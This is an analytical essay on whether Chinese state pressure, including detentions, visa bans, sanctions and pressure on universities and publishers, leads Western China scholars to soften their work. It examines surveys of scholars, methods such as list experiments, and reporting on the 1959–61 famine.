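In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked on China for the International Crisis Group, a think tank. Nine days earlier, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China accused Kovrig of espionage, held him for more than 1,000 days and released him in September 2021, just as Meng was allowed to go home. The timing strongly suggests that China was using him to get Meng back. If so, writing gentler reports would not have protected him, but his detention still gave other Western analysts a reason to reconsider travelling to China.

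The detention of Min Zin in June 2026 is weak evidence that China detains people for their research. He had flown to Kunming for a conference at the Yunnan Academy of Social Sciences, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026). Scholars at Risk (2026), which monitors attacks on academics, calls his detention apparent retaliation for exercising academic freedom and notes that his think tank's China desk publishes detailed analyses of Chinese infrastructure investments in Myanmar. But it does not identify a publication that angered anyone, and China may have had other reasons to detain him, since he was also a veteran of Myanmar's democracy movement who studied a civil war on China's border.

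Beijing has been more open about entry bans when it wanted to respond to another government's actions. In September 2020 state media announced that China had barred two prominent Australian critics of the Communist Party, the academic Clive Hamilton and the think-tank researcher Alex Joske, and called their work "anti-China". In the same announcement, state media mentioned that Australia had just revoked the visas of two Chinese scholars. Times Higher Education's *High-profile Australian academic banned from entering China* (2020) described the ban as largely symbolic.

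On 22 March 2021 the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans and four institutions, including two academics and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned the European measures as "based on nothing but lies and disinformation". Later that week China added British targets, including Joanne Smith Finley, an academic who had published an article on why scholars increasingly feared a genocide of the Uyghurs. The measures kept those named and their families out of China, Hong Kong and Macau, and stopped Chinese citizens and institutions from doing business with them, according to Times Higher Education's *China sanctions UK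 academic in Xinjiang row*.

These sanctions weaken Millward's advice of ten years earlier. Smith Finley's article appeared in an academic journal, and China also sanctioned a whole institute, which puts at risk colleagues who have never written about Xinjiang. But the timing depended on European governments. An analyst could publish for years without consequence, then become a convenient target when Beijing needed to respond to foreign sanctions. China retaliated this way again in December 2023, when it banned Kharon, an American research company that had worked on Xinjiang. A Chinese spokeswoman justified the response by accusing Washington of spreading false stories and illegally sanctioning Chinese officials and companies (Fortune, 2023).

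MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations against it and promised to keep publishing fact-based analysis. Thorsten Benner, who directs another Berlin think tank, said in Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* that a European conference had already withdrawn its invitation to one of the sanctioned researchers.

China has since lifted sanctions on politicians while apparently leaving those on researchers in place. A Chinese delegation met MERICS after the sanctions began, and two people briefed on the meeting told the South China Morning Post that Beijing seemed to want to step back, but no change followed. The European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* records the end of the measures against its members in 2025, after months of talks. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported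 on 1 May that MERICS was still on the list. In Britain, after the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that China had lifted sanctions on MPs and peers, seven current and former parliamentarians said that those on Smith Finley appeared to remain, according to Three FM's *China lifts sanctions on MPs and peers, Starmer says*. Research institutes have much less to bargain with than parliaments, which could offer Beijing renewed official dialogue in exchange.

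Hong Kong, where foreigners once studied China freely, now turns some of them away too. In *A List of Foreigners Barred from Hong Kong*, Kern had counted at least 22 publicly reported cases since 2019 by April 2026, when he added a French television journalist. His count includes people whom immigration officials never formally refused, such as a woman whose visa application spent so long in political screening that the organisers had to cancel the events she was due to attend.

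### Pressure on publishers and employers

A publisher or university that gives way to pressure can keep an analyst's candid work from readers. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked readers in China from hundreds of articles in *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal in the field, at the request of Chinese censors. It restored them within days, after academics protested. The scholars had not softened their work, and readers outside China could still see every article. The danger for Western scholarship was that editors who accepted such requests might later begin to choose articles with the Chinese market in mind.

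That kind of editorial choice is difficult to prove. In 2019 Timothy Grose accused *China and Asia*, a journal published by the Dutch company Brill, of censoring his review of a book about Han Chinese in Xinjiang. The editor, a professor in Hong Kong, agreed that he had suggested deletions but denied that they were censorship. He said the review went unpublished because a mix-up had produced two reviews outside the journal's theme. MCLC's *How a journal censored my review on Xinjiang* sets out both accounts. The editor's email to Grose could have come from fear of Beijing or from an attempt to correct a commissioning mistake.

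News organisations have faced the same pressure. After Bloomberg News published investigations in 2012 into the wealth of China's elite, China blocked its website and refused visas to its journalists. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Bloomberg had dropped an investigation into a billionaire's ties to Chinese leaders, and that its editor-in-chief had argued for protecting his reporters' access. The editor denied it and told the *Times* that the stories were "active and not spiked".

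Universities mostly failed to help the contributors to the Xinjiang book. Georgetown's president and provost wrote letters supporting Millward's visa applications, but the Chinese authorities ignored the letters. He then asked to join a Georgetown delegation to the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, and the university called the idea "a non-starter". At Miami University in Ohio, the geographer Stanley Toops appealed to the provost, who advised him to call his congressman. Toops thought the university was protecting its Chinese connections. Its Chinese undergraduates had increased from 16 to 434 between 2006 and 2010. The provost said this had not worried him and that he could do little because the Chinese government was not very accessible.

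Millward does not think money was the universities' direct motive. He describes an urge to keep the matter quiet, as if he had an embarrassing disease. He believed that universities could have ended the bans quickly by acting together, but Gladney disagreed completely. The National Committee's success with one visa partly supports Millward, although China refused him again the next year.

The case of Sheffield Hallam University in England is much better documented, because Laura Murphy, a professor there, used data protection law to obtain its internal documents. In 2021 she published a report on Uyghur forced labour in the solar panel industry, and her team followed it with studies of cotton and car parts. China denies that such forced labour exists. In August 2022 it blocked the university's websites and email. Leigh Day's *Sheffield Hallam University, recognising its failure to protect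 academic freedom* (2025), a statement by Murphy's solicitors, reports that Chinese security officers explicitly confirmed that the block was a response to the research, a clearer explanation than Link ever received.

In April 2024 three security officers visited the university's office in China and questioned a local employee for two hours about the research. That September the university told the officers it would not publish the last phase of the forced labour project. An internal summary quoted in the BBC's *Professor Laura Murphy says her academic freedom was traded for access* recorded that "immediately relations improved". Murphy was on leave at the time, advising the US government on its forced labour law. The university closed her unit and returned research money to funders. When she came back in early 2025, it told her she could not continue her work on forced labour in China.

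The university says it did not act out of commercial interest and that China is not a significant market. It enrolled only 73 students from there in 2024/25. But it had earned £3.8 million from China and Hong Kong in 2021/22, and a July 2024 internal email described keeping the business in China and publishing the research as "untenable bedfellows". The university also faced a libel suit from Smart Shirts, a Hong Kong clothing supplier, over one of the unit's reports, and its insurers had stopped covering defamation claims connected with the whole research institute. The loss of insurance may have been reason enough to stop publication, but it does not explain why officials told a foreign security service about it.

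After Murphy threatened to take the university to court, it apologised and, in October 2025, lifted the restriction, according to Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Government Threatens Academic Freedom in the UK*. Murphy had not censored herself, and she announced plans for new projects on technology supply chains. A survey asking whether she had softened her work would have missed the restriction. The Chinese officers did not need to frighten her, because they could threaten her employer's staff and income.

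### Cases that stay out of sight

Almost everyone named so far either chose to speak publicly or had a ban that China announced, but others kept quiet. Link describes two assistant professors who were blacklisted, apparently for attending a conference on Xinjiang. Chinese consular officials told them to be more careful in what they said and wrote, and not to "hurt the feelings of the Chinese people". Both were furious, but they were approaching tenure decisions and asked Link to keep their names secret. One later got a visa. Such people do not appear in any public list of bans, so those lists must be incomplete.

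The count also depends on what qualifies as a ban. The security ministry's answer to Link's letter implied 18 names in about 2003, and ten years later Link put the number of China scholars who could not work in the country at "a dozen or so". Reports usually refer to the "Xinjiang 13", but Millward objects that some of the Xinjiang book's contributors never applied for a visa after 2003. Even with an exact count, estimating the risk to a typical scholar would require knowing how many people wrote on similar subjects and travelled freely. Gladney notes that people who wrote much more critical works than the Xinjiang book still visited China.

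Fear can also affect people who are in little danger. The Princeton student who gave up an internship at Human Rights Watch was one of several people who came to Link for advice. Another was the president of the student body, whom the Chinese government had invited on a three-week trip with his counterparts from other Ivy League universities. He asked whether he could mention his friends from Taiwan, or even say the words "Dalai Lama". Neither student had written anything about China that officials might have punished, and Link thought both were far more cautious than they needed to be.

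Millward likewise heard of American scholars who avoided topics, withdrew papers from collections or hesitated to have their work translated because of what had happened to him and his co-authors. He thought they had drawn the wrong lesson. Their decisions probably affected the literature more than the bans did, but nobody can say by how much, since there is no record of the papers they would have written. Link's stories prove that some students make such decisions, but not how many.

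### Whether banned analysts wrote more freely

If fear of losing access restrains analysts, those who have lost access should become more outspoken. Link says he did, and after 1996 he helped edit *The Tiananmen Papers* and wrote the anaconda essay. But he was already criticising Chinese censorship before the ban. He also still hoped to return, and wrote his polite letter to Zhu Rongji in the same year that the essay appeared, so the hope of a visa had not kept him quiet.

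Millward's publications allow a better test because they stay close to one subject. His chapters in the 2004 book did not cover Xinjiang under Communist rule, but *Eurasian Crossroads*, a history he published while he was unable to get regular visas, did. In a 2006 study he disputed the official claim that international Islamist terrorism was behind unrest in the region. In December 2010 he edited a journal issue on the previous year's riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, in which he argued that official propaganda and restrictions on the media had helped the violence spread. His work became more sensitive after the ban, as the theory predicts.

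However, Millward was trying to get back into China for much of that period, and he wrote to the ambassador in the same year as his study of terrorism. He received another visa a few months after the issue on the riots came out. He was no less outspoken once he could travel again. APARC's *Unpacking the Crisis in Xinjiang* summarises a later conversation at Stanford in which he discussed the camps, digital surveillance and forced labour. By then China's policy in Xinjiang had become much harsher, so an author with unchanged standards would have criticised it more severely. The simplest reading is that Millward was never very afraid of publishing in academic journals, and that the ban made little difference to what he was willing to write.

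The bans affected what the authors could learn. Every example Link collected on the spot for his 2013 book on the Chinese language dated from 1996 or earlier. Peter Perdue, a historian who contributed to the Xinjiang book, had to move a research fellowship from Beijing to Taiwan. Rudelson nearly lost his job at Dartmouth, which included leading a summer programme in China, when he could not get a visa. In 2011 he left to teach at a girls' school in Dallas. Millward and his co-authors became more guarded when talking to Chinese scholars about Xinjiang. The organisers of several symposia outside China did not invite Han Chinese colleagues from the mainland, in case they reported on the other participants.

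## What surveys of China scholars have found

Before 2018, both sides of the argument about self-censorship relied on anecdotes and personal testimony, as CSIS noted when it hosted a presentation of the first large survey in October 2018. A survey can also count scholars who never got into trouble, who supply few of the anecdotes. For that survey, Greitens and Truex emailed 1,967 China scholars based outside the mainland in May 2018 and asked about 13 kinds of repressive experience over the previous ten years. By the end of June, 562 had completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 28.6%.

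The mailing list came from the membership of the Association for Asian Studies, conference programmes, ten years of *China Quarterly* authors, and lists of think-tank researchers and female experts. Of those who replied, 64% worked in the United States and about two thirds were political scientists or historians. Only 37 worked at think tanks or other non-profits. The results therefore describe academics much better than they describe people who write policy reports for a living.

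### How often officials interfered

Excluding Chinese citizens, who do not need a visa, about 5% of the scholars had had trouble getting one. Only six people reported an outright refusal, because consulates often never issue the visa. One scholar had an official invitation to a conference but mentioned on the form that they planned to visit a second place afterwards. Consular staff telephoned the scholar and both hosts, and the visa did not come in time. Twelve people (2.1%) believed that China had blacklisted them, and another 14 were unsure. The twelve had worked on human rights, Tibet, Taiwan, elite politics or the Mao period, and about half lacked tenure.

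Problems with archive access were much more common. Among scholars who used archives, 26% had been unable to see an archive or particular documents in it, and among historians the figure was 41%. Archivists usually said that staff were digitising or reorganising the files, and rarely that a subject was sensitive. Junior employees sometimes let slip that the material was available, but not to foreigners.

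About 9% of respondents (51 people) had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for being questioned by the authorities. One scholar had a chat with the local police every three or four months. Another, who had been interviewing protesters in an industrial area, spent more than an hour answering questions at a police station. Twelve percent of respondents said officials had contacted a Chinese colleague or friend of theirs. Fourteen people (2.5%) reported temporary detention or physical intimidation, including one whom security staff held in a hotel for three days. Greitens and Truex found no evidence that officials had physically harmed any of them.

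Fifty-seven percent of the sample had experienced none of the 13 kinds of interference listed. But many of these scholars had spent little time in China, and every kind except visa refusal was more common among scholars who had spent more than a year there in the previous decade. Of the scholars who had done that much fieldwork, 17% knew that officials had approached a colleague or friend about them.

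Greitens and Truex concluded that visa decisions depend to some extent on a scholar's topic, while questioning and surveillance depend more on local officials trying to avoid trouble in their own area. A scholar typically attracted attention by turning up at a protest, giving a talk or asking for a file. If Greitens and Truex are right, much of the interference they counted gives scholars little reason to soften their conclusions, because local officials were reacting to what scholars did in China rather than to what they published.

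Respondents felt that conditions were getting worse, but when Greitens and Truex looked at the dates of incidents, they found a clear increase only in refusals of particular archival documents. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since most other incidents were too rare to show a trend. Their survey also closed six months before China detained Michael Kovrig. In 2024 Truex wrote that events had cut short the survey's "shelf life", and that its findings might no longer hold.

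### What scholars changed

Two thirds of the respondents (67%) considered their research sensitive, including 14% who considered it very sensitive. Yet 68% had never received any direct indication of this from the Chinese government. Many had adapted their work at some point in their careers:

- 48.9% had described a project in different language while in China.
- 23.7% had shifted a project towards something less sensitive.
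- 15.5% had decided not to pursue a project because of its sensitivity.
- 1.6% had published anonymously.

Rewording a project for local officials doesn't necessarily change what a scholar later writes. Changing a project's focus or dropping it does affect what readers can learn, but scholars don't always do this because they fear punishment. One respondent had stopped trying to do fieldwork in Xinjiang because it could put informants at risk, and asked, "Is this self-censorship?" Under the definition used here, it is source protection, but the survey would count it as a project dropped for sensitivity, the same as one dropped to keep a visa.

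Differences between disciplines suggest that concern for other people explains a good part of why scholars change or drop projects. Historians had the most trouble in archives, but only 13.1% had shifted a project's focus and 8.2% had dropped one. Among anthropologists, who work closely with living informants, 39.5% had shifted a project's focus and 27.9% had dropped one. Anthropologists may also have feared for themselves, since 20.9% had been questioned by the authorities, a higher share than in any other discipline.

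If fear of losing access drives these decisions, scholars without tenure, who have more to lose, should adapt more often. The survey partly supports this. Among graduate students, 38% had shifted a project's focus, compared with 19.8% of full professors, even though the professors had had many more years to do so. But the two groups were about equally likely to have dropped a project. Only 42 graduate students took part, and some professors may have forgotten what they changed decades ago.

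While 15.5% of respondents said they had dropped a project, 33.1% said they knew somebody else in the field who had. This gap could arise without anyone hiding their own decisions if each respondent knew whether two or three colleagues had dropped a project. If 15.5% of scholars have done so, there is a 29% chance that at least one of two colleagues has, and a 40% chance that at least one of three has.

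### What respondents meant by self-censorship

About 70% of respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the China field, 22% were neutral and 7% disagreed. A significant number also wrote that they did not self-censor. Both answers can be honest, because a scholar may think only a minority of colleagues self-censor and still consider it a problem. The 70% figure measures respondents' opinion of the field and does not estimate how many scholars self-censor.

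The written comments are more informative, because respondents used "self-censorship" to mean very different things. Many thought it acceptable, and often a duty, to choose words carefully during fieldwork. Some said the same of talks in China, provided that their research and writing did not change. A respondent with family in China wrote of self-censorship that "We all must." Others said that much of what outsiders call self-censorship protects informants who have little chance of leaving the country.

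No respondent defended changing research findings to please the Party, but respondents disagreed about opinion articles and media interviews. Some suspected colleagues of avoiding public criticism to keep their access, while others saw commentary as optional, especially on topics outside a scholar's expertise. One thought that self-censorship, if it happened, was more likely in prominent opinion pieces than in journal articles. Perry Link's story of the scholar who turned down a television interview about Falun Gong is consistent with this view. The distinction matters for policy because officials and journalists are more likely to read an opinion piece than *The China Quarterly*.

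Several respondents thought that the field leaned towards criticism of the Party. Closed archives attract ambitious researchers because the closure suggests there is something worth hiding, and in some circles being blacklisted is a "badge of honour". One respondent had noticed many very critical publications but added, "What I can't know is how many pieces were never submitted for review."

When Greitens and Truex asked what affected research and publications, 20% of respondents rated political pressure from China very important, compared with 41% for the demands of tenure and promotion and 35% for funding. That 20% is a large minority, though some may have been thinking of closed archives rather than fear. The categories also overlap. An assistant professor who avoids Tibet because a refused visa would mean no book, and therefore no tenure, could reasonably cite either Chinese pressure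 or the demands of tenure.

In China, 18% of respondents had had a publication censored, and more than a third of those scholars had received no warning. This affected Chinese readers, but a scholar whose translated book lost a chapter in Beijing could still publish the whole text in English.

### Japan in 2025

Ito and colleagues adapted the questionnaire for China scholars in Japan and sent it out in March 2025. Of the 574 people they reached, 362 gave usable replies, a response rate of 63.1%. Some 27.1% of respondents had met at least one obstacle in their research over the previous ten years. The most common were officials approaching the scholars' Chinese contacts (7.7%), refusals in archives (7.5%) and cancelled interviews (6.6%). About 3% reported physical threats or temporary detention.

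These rates are mostly lower than those of 2018, although research in China had become harder since then. One reason is that nearly half of the Japanese sample worked in literature, philosophy or history, and some studied periods more than a thousand years ago. But even among historians, only 22.5% had been refused archives or materials, compared with 41% in the earlier survey. The Japanese survey's higher response rate may also matter. If scholars who have had trouble are more likely to answer a survey about it, Greitens and Truex's figures are too high, and the Japanese figures should be more accurate.

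Ito and colleagues also state that about half of the respondents in 2018 were Chinese citizens, but the tables that Greitens and Truex published suggest a much smaller share. In those tables, archives had turned away 4.3% of Chinese citizens, 16.2% of other respondents and 14.7% of the whole sample. If half of the sample had been Chinese, the overall rate would have been about 10%. The percentages for Chinese citizens fit a group of about 69 people, or 12% of the sample. The share matters because a survey in which half of the respondents were Chinese would be much weaker evidence about Western analysts.

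In Japan, 10.5% of scholars had abandoned a project or publication because of its sensitivity, and 13.8% had changed a project's focus or methods. The most common precaution, taken by 24.9%, was to avoid naming Chinese collaborators or sources in print. Scholars do this mostly to protect sources, but it also prevents readers from checking claims whose sources are hidden.

About 32% of respondents said that the detentions of scholars from Japanese institutions had influenced their choice of topic at least to some degree, and slightly fewer said the same about their methods or where they published. This pattern fits Link's argument that a few unexplained arrests make many people cautious. Scholars who had met obstacles themselves were the most likely to take precautions, although some of them may have worked on riskier subjects from the start.

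Some scholars came under pressure in their home countries. A Chinese diplomat told one political scientist where they had been and whom they had met, and said China disapproved of their public statements in Japan. Unlike being refused access to a provincial archive, such a warning gives an analyst a direct reason to soften their commentary. Ito and colleagues also found that think-tank researchers reported somewhat greater risks than university staff, perhaps because Chinese officials pay more attention to work that looks relevant to policy.

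Ito and colleagues added a question about teaching. Among respondents who supervised graduate students, 43.2% had encouraged a student to consider political sensitivity when choosing a topic, or to reconsider a topic because of it. The figure was 55.6% in political science and law, and 24.1% in literature. Ito and colleagues fear that this will leave the next generation less able to analyse contemporary China. Their question does not distinguish warnings about real danger from advice that steers students away from good dissertations, and several supervisors said they advised Chinese students who planned to go home differently. Still, a student who avoids a topic on a supervisor's advice never starts the project, so a later survey would not count it as abandoned.

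### Teachers in the United States and Britain

Newland's *Teaching Chinese Politics in the “New Cold War”* compares what teachers feared with what had happened to them. In the summer of 2022 she surveyed 510 people who taught Chinese or East Asian politics at American colleges, and 169 replied. Of the 144 who answered the questions about personal consequences, 50 worried that their course content might cost them a Chinese visa, but only two had had difficulty getting one in the previous five years. Forty-seven worried that students would report on the course to Chinese officials, and four believed that this had happened.

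British evidence is weaker. In late 2020 researchers at Exeter, Oxford and Portsmouth emailed about 25,000 academics in social science and humanities departments about threats to academic freedom. Two of the four researchers belonged to a group that campaigns on the issue. Around 1,500 academics (6%) replied, of whom 69 specialised in China. Among these China specialists, 41% said they censored themselves when teaching students from authoritarian states, about twice the rate for all respondents.

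Respondents also said whether they censored themselves when reporting fieldwork findings, a topic closer to published judgments than anything in the other surveys. Among China specialists, 22% said they did, compared with 26% of Africa specialists and 19% of Europe specialists. The difference between China specialists and other respondents was not statistically significant. Since Europe specialists reported a similar rate, much of this self-censorship probably has causes other than the Chinese state, such as promises of confidentiality to interviewees.

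The charity UK-China Transparency published a gloomier report in August 2025. It was based on an anonymous survey of 50 academics, according to JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025). Times Higher Education's *China's campus repression being 'partially replicated' in UK* (2025) reports that 58% agreed that work on sensitive topics made it harder to get or keep a visa for fieldwork, and 12% disagreed. One respondent said a visiting Chinese academic had whispered "We're watching you" during an event.

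Other answers in the same report were more mixed. While 38% of respondents said concerns about relations with China had made original investigative research harder, 46% did not think so. Of those who taught Chinese students, 11% (about four people) had altered their teaching to avoid tension in class or silence on sensitive topics. Because the sample was only 50 people, the report is better evidence that such incidents happen than of how common they are.

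| Survey | Replies | What had happened | What people feared or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greitens and Truex, mostly US, 2018 | 562 of 1,967 (28.6%) | 5% had visa trouble; 9% had "tea" with the authorities | 67% thought their work sensitive; 15.5% dropped a project |
| British social science and humanities academics, 2020 | About 1,500 of 25,000 (6%); 69 China specialists | Not measured | 22% of China specialists self-censored in reporting fieldwork |
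| Newland, US teachers, 2022 | 169 of 510 (33%) | 2 of 144 had visa trouble | 50 of 144 feared a visa refusal |
| Ito and colleagues, Japan, 2025 | 362 of 574 (63.1%) | 27.1% met an obstacle | 10.5% abandoned work; 43.2% of supervisors raised sensitivity with students |
| UK-China Transparency, 2025 | 50 | Individual accounts of harassment | 58% thought sensitive topics made visas harder to get |

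These surveys are good evidence that scholars face Chinese pressure and perceive it. They also establish that a sizeable minority change or abandon projects, though often for the sake of other people. They provide almost no evidence that published conclusions become more favourable to the Chinese government. No survey of authors could establish that the pressure gives Western readers a false picture, because that depends on what the authors got wrong and what else their readers know.

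### Why fear exceeds experience

Two teachers in Newland's survey had had trouble with a visa, and 25 times as many feared a refusal. Newland rejects the conclusion that these fears were unfounded, as do Greitens and Truex. Newland points out that widespread worry may mean that vague threats are working as intended, and that hardly anybody applied for a Chinese visa between 2020 and late 2022, while the border was closed. If only a few of the teachers applied, two may be a large share of them.

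The questions about fear and experience also cover different periods. Newland asked about the past five years, but a teacher worries about the rest of a career. If 5% of scholars have visa trouble in any ten years, as in the 2018 survey, and the risk is the same for everyone and in every decade, a scholar starting a thirty-year career has about a 14% chance of running into trouble at least once. It is reasonable to worry about that, because visa trouble could ruin a research project, even if most of it turns out to be temporary.

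Punishment may also be rare because scholars avoid whatever provokes it, but this can explain only part of the gap. Three quarters of the respondents in 2018 had never moved a project to a less sensitive focus, and many of those who studied ethnicity, religion or human rights had experienced no trouble.

To find out whether scholars exaggerate the danger, a researcher would need numerical estimates from them. Respondents could estimate how many of a hundred colleagues with similar research will have visa trouble in the next five years, and the researcher could later check how many did. A worried scholar might give any estimate from 1% to 50%. In the calculation of an author deciding whether to publish a critical passage, an increase in the estimated risk from 2% to 10% reversed the decision.

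### Who did not answer

In 2018, 1,405 people on the mailing list did not complete the survey, and their experiences could change the results a good deal. If none of them had been invited to tea, the rate for the whole list would be 2.6% instead of 9%. If they had been invited twice as often as those who replied, it would be nearly 16%.

It is hard to guess which is closer. Scholars with an experience to report have more reason to complete a questionnaire, but those whom the police have warned may not want to describe it through the personalised email link that the 2018 survey used. Some people never saw the invitation because their university's spam filter blocked it.

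Greitens and Truex found their respondents through conferences, journals and membership lists, so they were likely to miss anyone whom a ban had driven out of research. Justin Rudelson, who left Dartmouth after his visa troubles, is the kind of person this method would miss. It would also miss students who chose to study another country after hearing about the blacklist. Both omissions make the effects of Chinese pressure look smaller than they are, and a higher response rate would not correct them.

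### Asking without requiring a confession

The scholars in the 2018 survey all objected to altering findings, so anyone who admitted doing so would have been confessing to what colleagues regard as misconduct. Anonymity makes admitting it easier, but some people will not admit it even to themselves. Direct questions therefore probably undercount softened judgments by an unknown amount.

A list experiment lets people answer without revealing what they did. The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a book this year", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have softened a published conclusion to protect my access to China". If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means that about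 20% of the second group have softened a conclusion. The researcher cannot tell who they are unless someone reports that all five are true.

Political scientists have used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in China. In one study, described by USC Dornsife, support was between 50% and 70% in list experiments and about 90% in surveys that asked directly. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found a gap of 16 to 22 percentage points. The gap among foreign scholars could be quite different, because they would be hiding something from their colleagues rather than from their own government.

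The main difficulty with list experiments is that there are too few China scholars to produce precise results. Asking respondents how many statements are true of them, instead of asking about the sensitive one directly, adds a lot of random variation. If people's totals typically differ from the average by about one statement, a list experiment with 562 respondents has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a result of 20% would be compatible with anything from 3% to 37%. If all 1,967 people on the 2018 mailing list had replied, the margin would still have been about nine points. Reducing it to five would take more than 6,000 respondents. Researchers can reduce the margin somewhat by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that the totals vary less.

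Even a very large list experiment would measure only the softening that scholars know they are doing. Carsten Holz thought many of his colleagues pleased the Party without noticing. A scholar who adopted the Party's vocabulary years ago and now finds it natural would honestly leave the sensitive statement out of their total.

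## Whether access changes published judgments where this can be checked

Analysts may not admit, or even know, that they have softened a conclusion, but readers can compare the published work with facts that emerge later. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 allows such a comparison. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to transform the economy through rural communes. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, reports that specialist demographers put the death toll between 18 million and 32.5 million. During the famine, some Western writers toured China as guests, while others followed events from Hong Kong or Washington.

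### Visitors and outsiders during the famine

Edgar Snow had better access than any other American writer. In 1936 he spent four months with Mao's guerrillas, and his book about them, *Red Star Over China*, became an international best seller. He returned in 1960 for five months and interviewed Mao and the premier, Zhou Enlai. In another book, *The Other Side of the River*, he described a severe food shortage but "no visible starvation", and made fun of people who believed there was a famine.

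In ChinaFile's *Message from Mao*, a 1989 review of John Maxwell Hamilton's biography of Edgar Snow, the journalist Jonathan Mirsky criticised Snow's reporting. Hamilton had written that Snow, like any reporter, wanted to keep his contacts, and that good news from China also vindicated his earlier predictions. Snow did check small things. When a woman told him that a child's teeth were black from eating too much sugar, he found out that sugar was rationed. But he accepted Mao's and Zhou's assurances about the food supply.

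Snow's writing from ten years later gives better evidence of softening. By then most of the senior leaders he had known in the 1930s were dead, in prison or under house arrest. According to Hamilton, he worried about them in private, but he did not mention them in his April 1971 article for *Life*. His motive is harder to establish. He had lost his American magazine work in the McCarthy years and thought he was correcting a deep prejudice against China. He may have kept quiet to help correct that prejudice, out of loyalty to old friends, or because he wanted to be invited back. Only the last would be self-censorship as defined here.

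Mirsky had once kept quiet himself, after touring China in 1972 with a group of sympathisers. Some of them were sickened by the lies they heard and wanted to say so when they got home, but others persuaded them that the cause of peace came first. "I'm sorry I gave in," he wrote in Fairbank and Mirsky's *Mao and Snow*, an exchange of letters about the review. Years later one of the group's guides told him that the hosts had set out to deceive the visitors, but that the visitors had "wanted to be deceived".

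Several other eminent visitors failed to recognise the famine. *The Great Intellectual Famine* (Moynihan, 2010) quotes Field Marshal Montgomery, who went twice and found "no large-scale famine, just shortages in certain areas". François Mitterrand, the future French president, came home calling Mao a humanist. In Times Higher Education's *Hidden hunger, shameful secrets* (1996), the economist Carl Riskin adds the president of the Royal Society and a former head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation to the list. None of these men made a living from access to China, so fear of losing it is a poor explanation for their mistake.

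What they could see explains more. The worst-hit regions were mostly in west-central China, far from foreigners' travel routes, and Riskin notes that many Chinese held a view similar to Snow's based on their own experience. Even in Anhui, the province with the heaviest losses, the death rate rose by 260% in urban areas but almost eightfold in rural ones. John Fairbank, a Harvard historian who had known Snow since 1932, defended him by arguing that a reporter could penetrate the fragmented China of the 1930s far more easily than the tightly controlled country of 1960. Mirsky answered that Snow could certainly have found out about the famine, because it was common knowledge in Hong Kong.

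László Ladány, a Jesuit priest who edited *China News Analysis*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, was one of the people in Hong Kong who knew about the famine. In August 1962 he published a "realistic estimate" of 50 million deaths from starvation and deficiency diseases, based on refugees' reports and letters from the mainland. *The Other China* (London and London, 1976) cites his figures for food parcels posted by Hong Kong residents to relatives in China, which rose from 870,000 in 1959 to 3.7 million in 1961.

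Ladány was right that there had been a catastrophe, but his figure was at least one and a half times the demographers' highest estimate. The historian Frank Dikötter has since argued for a minimum of 45 million, which would make Ladány's figure nearly right. Ó Gráda rejects that number because it assumes an implausibly low death rate in normal years. In an essay reprinted in Barmé and Leys (2018), *Watching China Watching (II)*, the Belgian sinologist Simon Leys explains that Ladány's newsletter drew only on official Chinese newspapers and radio, on the principle that even propaganda has to start from some facts. Ladány's estimate of famine deaths evidently departed from this safer practice.

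Joseph Alsop, a Washington columnist and supporter of the Chinese Nationalists, also had no access to the mainland. He was the most influential advocate of the view that China was starving, and made the case in *On China's Descending Spiral*, published in *The China Quarterly* in 1962. His explanation was much worse than his diagnosis, because he thought Mao was deliberately starving a third of the population to make development easier, a theory Riskin calls lunacy. The article also came late, since according to Riskin death rates outside Sichuan had generally returned to normal by 1962.

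*The China Quarterly* published a set of fairly sceptical replies to Alsop from academics and other experts, who had some reason for doubt. Most refugees came from one part of Guangdong province, next to Hong Kong, and might not have been typical. Hong Kong doctors examined thousands of people who crossed the border in May 1962 and found no clinical signs of malnutrition in any of them. An expert could therefore have doubted Alsop because of the doctors' findings rather than to protect a visa.

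The evidence from emigrants became stronger once someone collected it systematically. Every year from 1965 to 1975, Miriam and Ivan London interviewed people who had left China. They first asked about other subjects, but began asking about hunger because so many people raised it unprompted. One peasant from Guangdong, who was about 11 during the famine, said that nearly half of his brigade of 2,000 people had died. Another said that nobody had actually died of hunger, but that some people "swelled up and got sick and died", so he could have honestly told a visitor that there had been no famine.

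Analysts working from outside China could still be wrong. CIA analysts doubted some of China's economic figures in the late 1950s but relied on them enough to issue an upbeat forecast, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *CIA releases records on communist-era intelligence of China*. As late as 1969, a Harvard economist wrote that good policy and transport had saved China from many millions of deaths. The people who got closest to the truth read private letters and talked to people who had lived in the villages. On this record, a reader in 1961 should have asked where writers got their information before asking whether they were afraid to criticize China.

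Alsop eventually visited China in the early 1970s. Afterwards he told the National Press Club that the Chinese system was achieving much more practical success than he had supposed, and Time remarked on his new tone. Critics of access would like to make more comparisons like this, between what the same author wrote before and after a visit. But such a comparison can't show whether the author was trying to please his hosts, had been misled by them, or had been too pessimistic before.

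### Newspapers on press trips and after expulsions

Few researchers have compared published work on China by authors with different levels of access, and most of those who have studied newspapers. No study appears to have sorted scholars' books and articles by whether the author could get a visa and then scored their conclusions. Such a study would be hard to do because scholars publish slowly and move between subjects. Newspapers are easier to study because they publish thousands of comparable articles, and the dates on which their access changed are often known.

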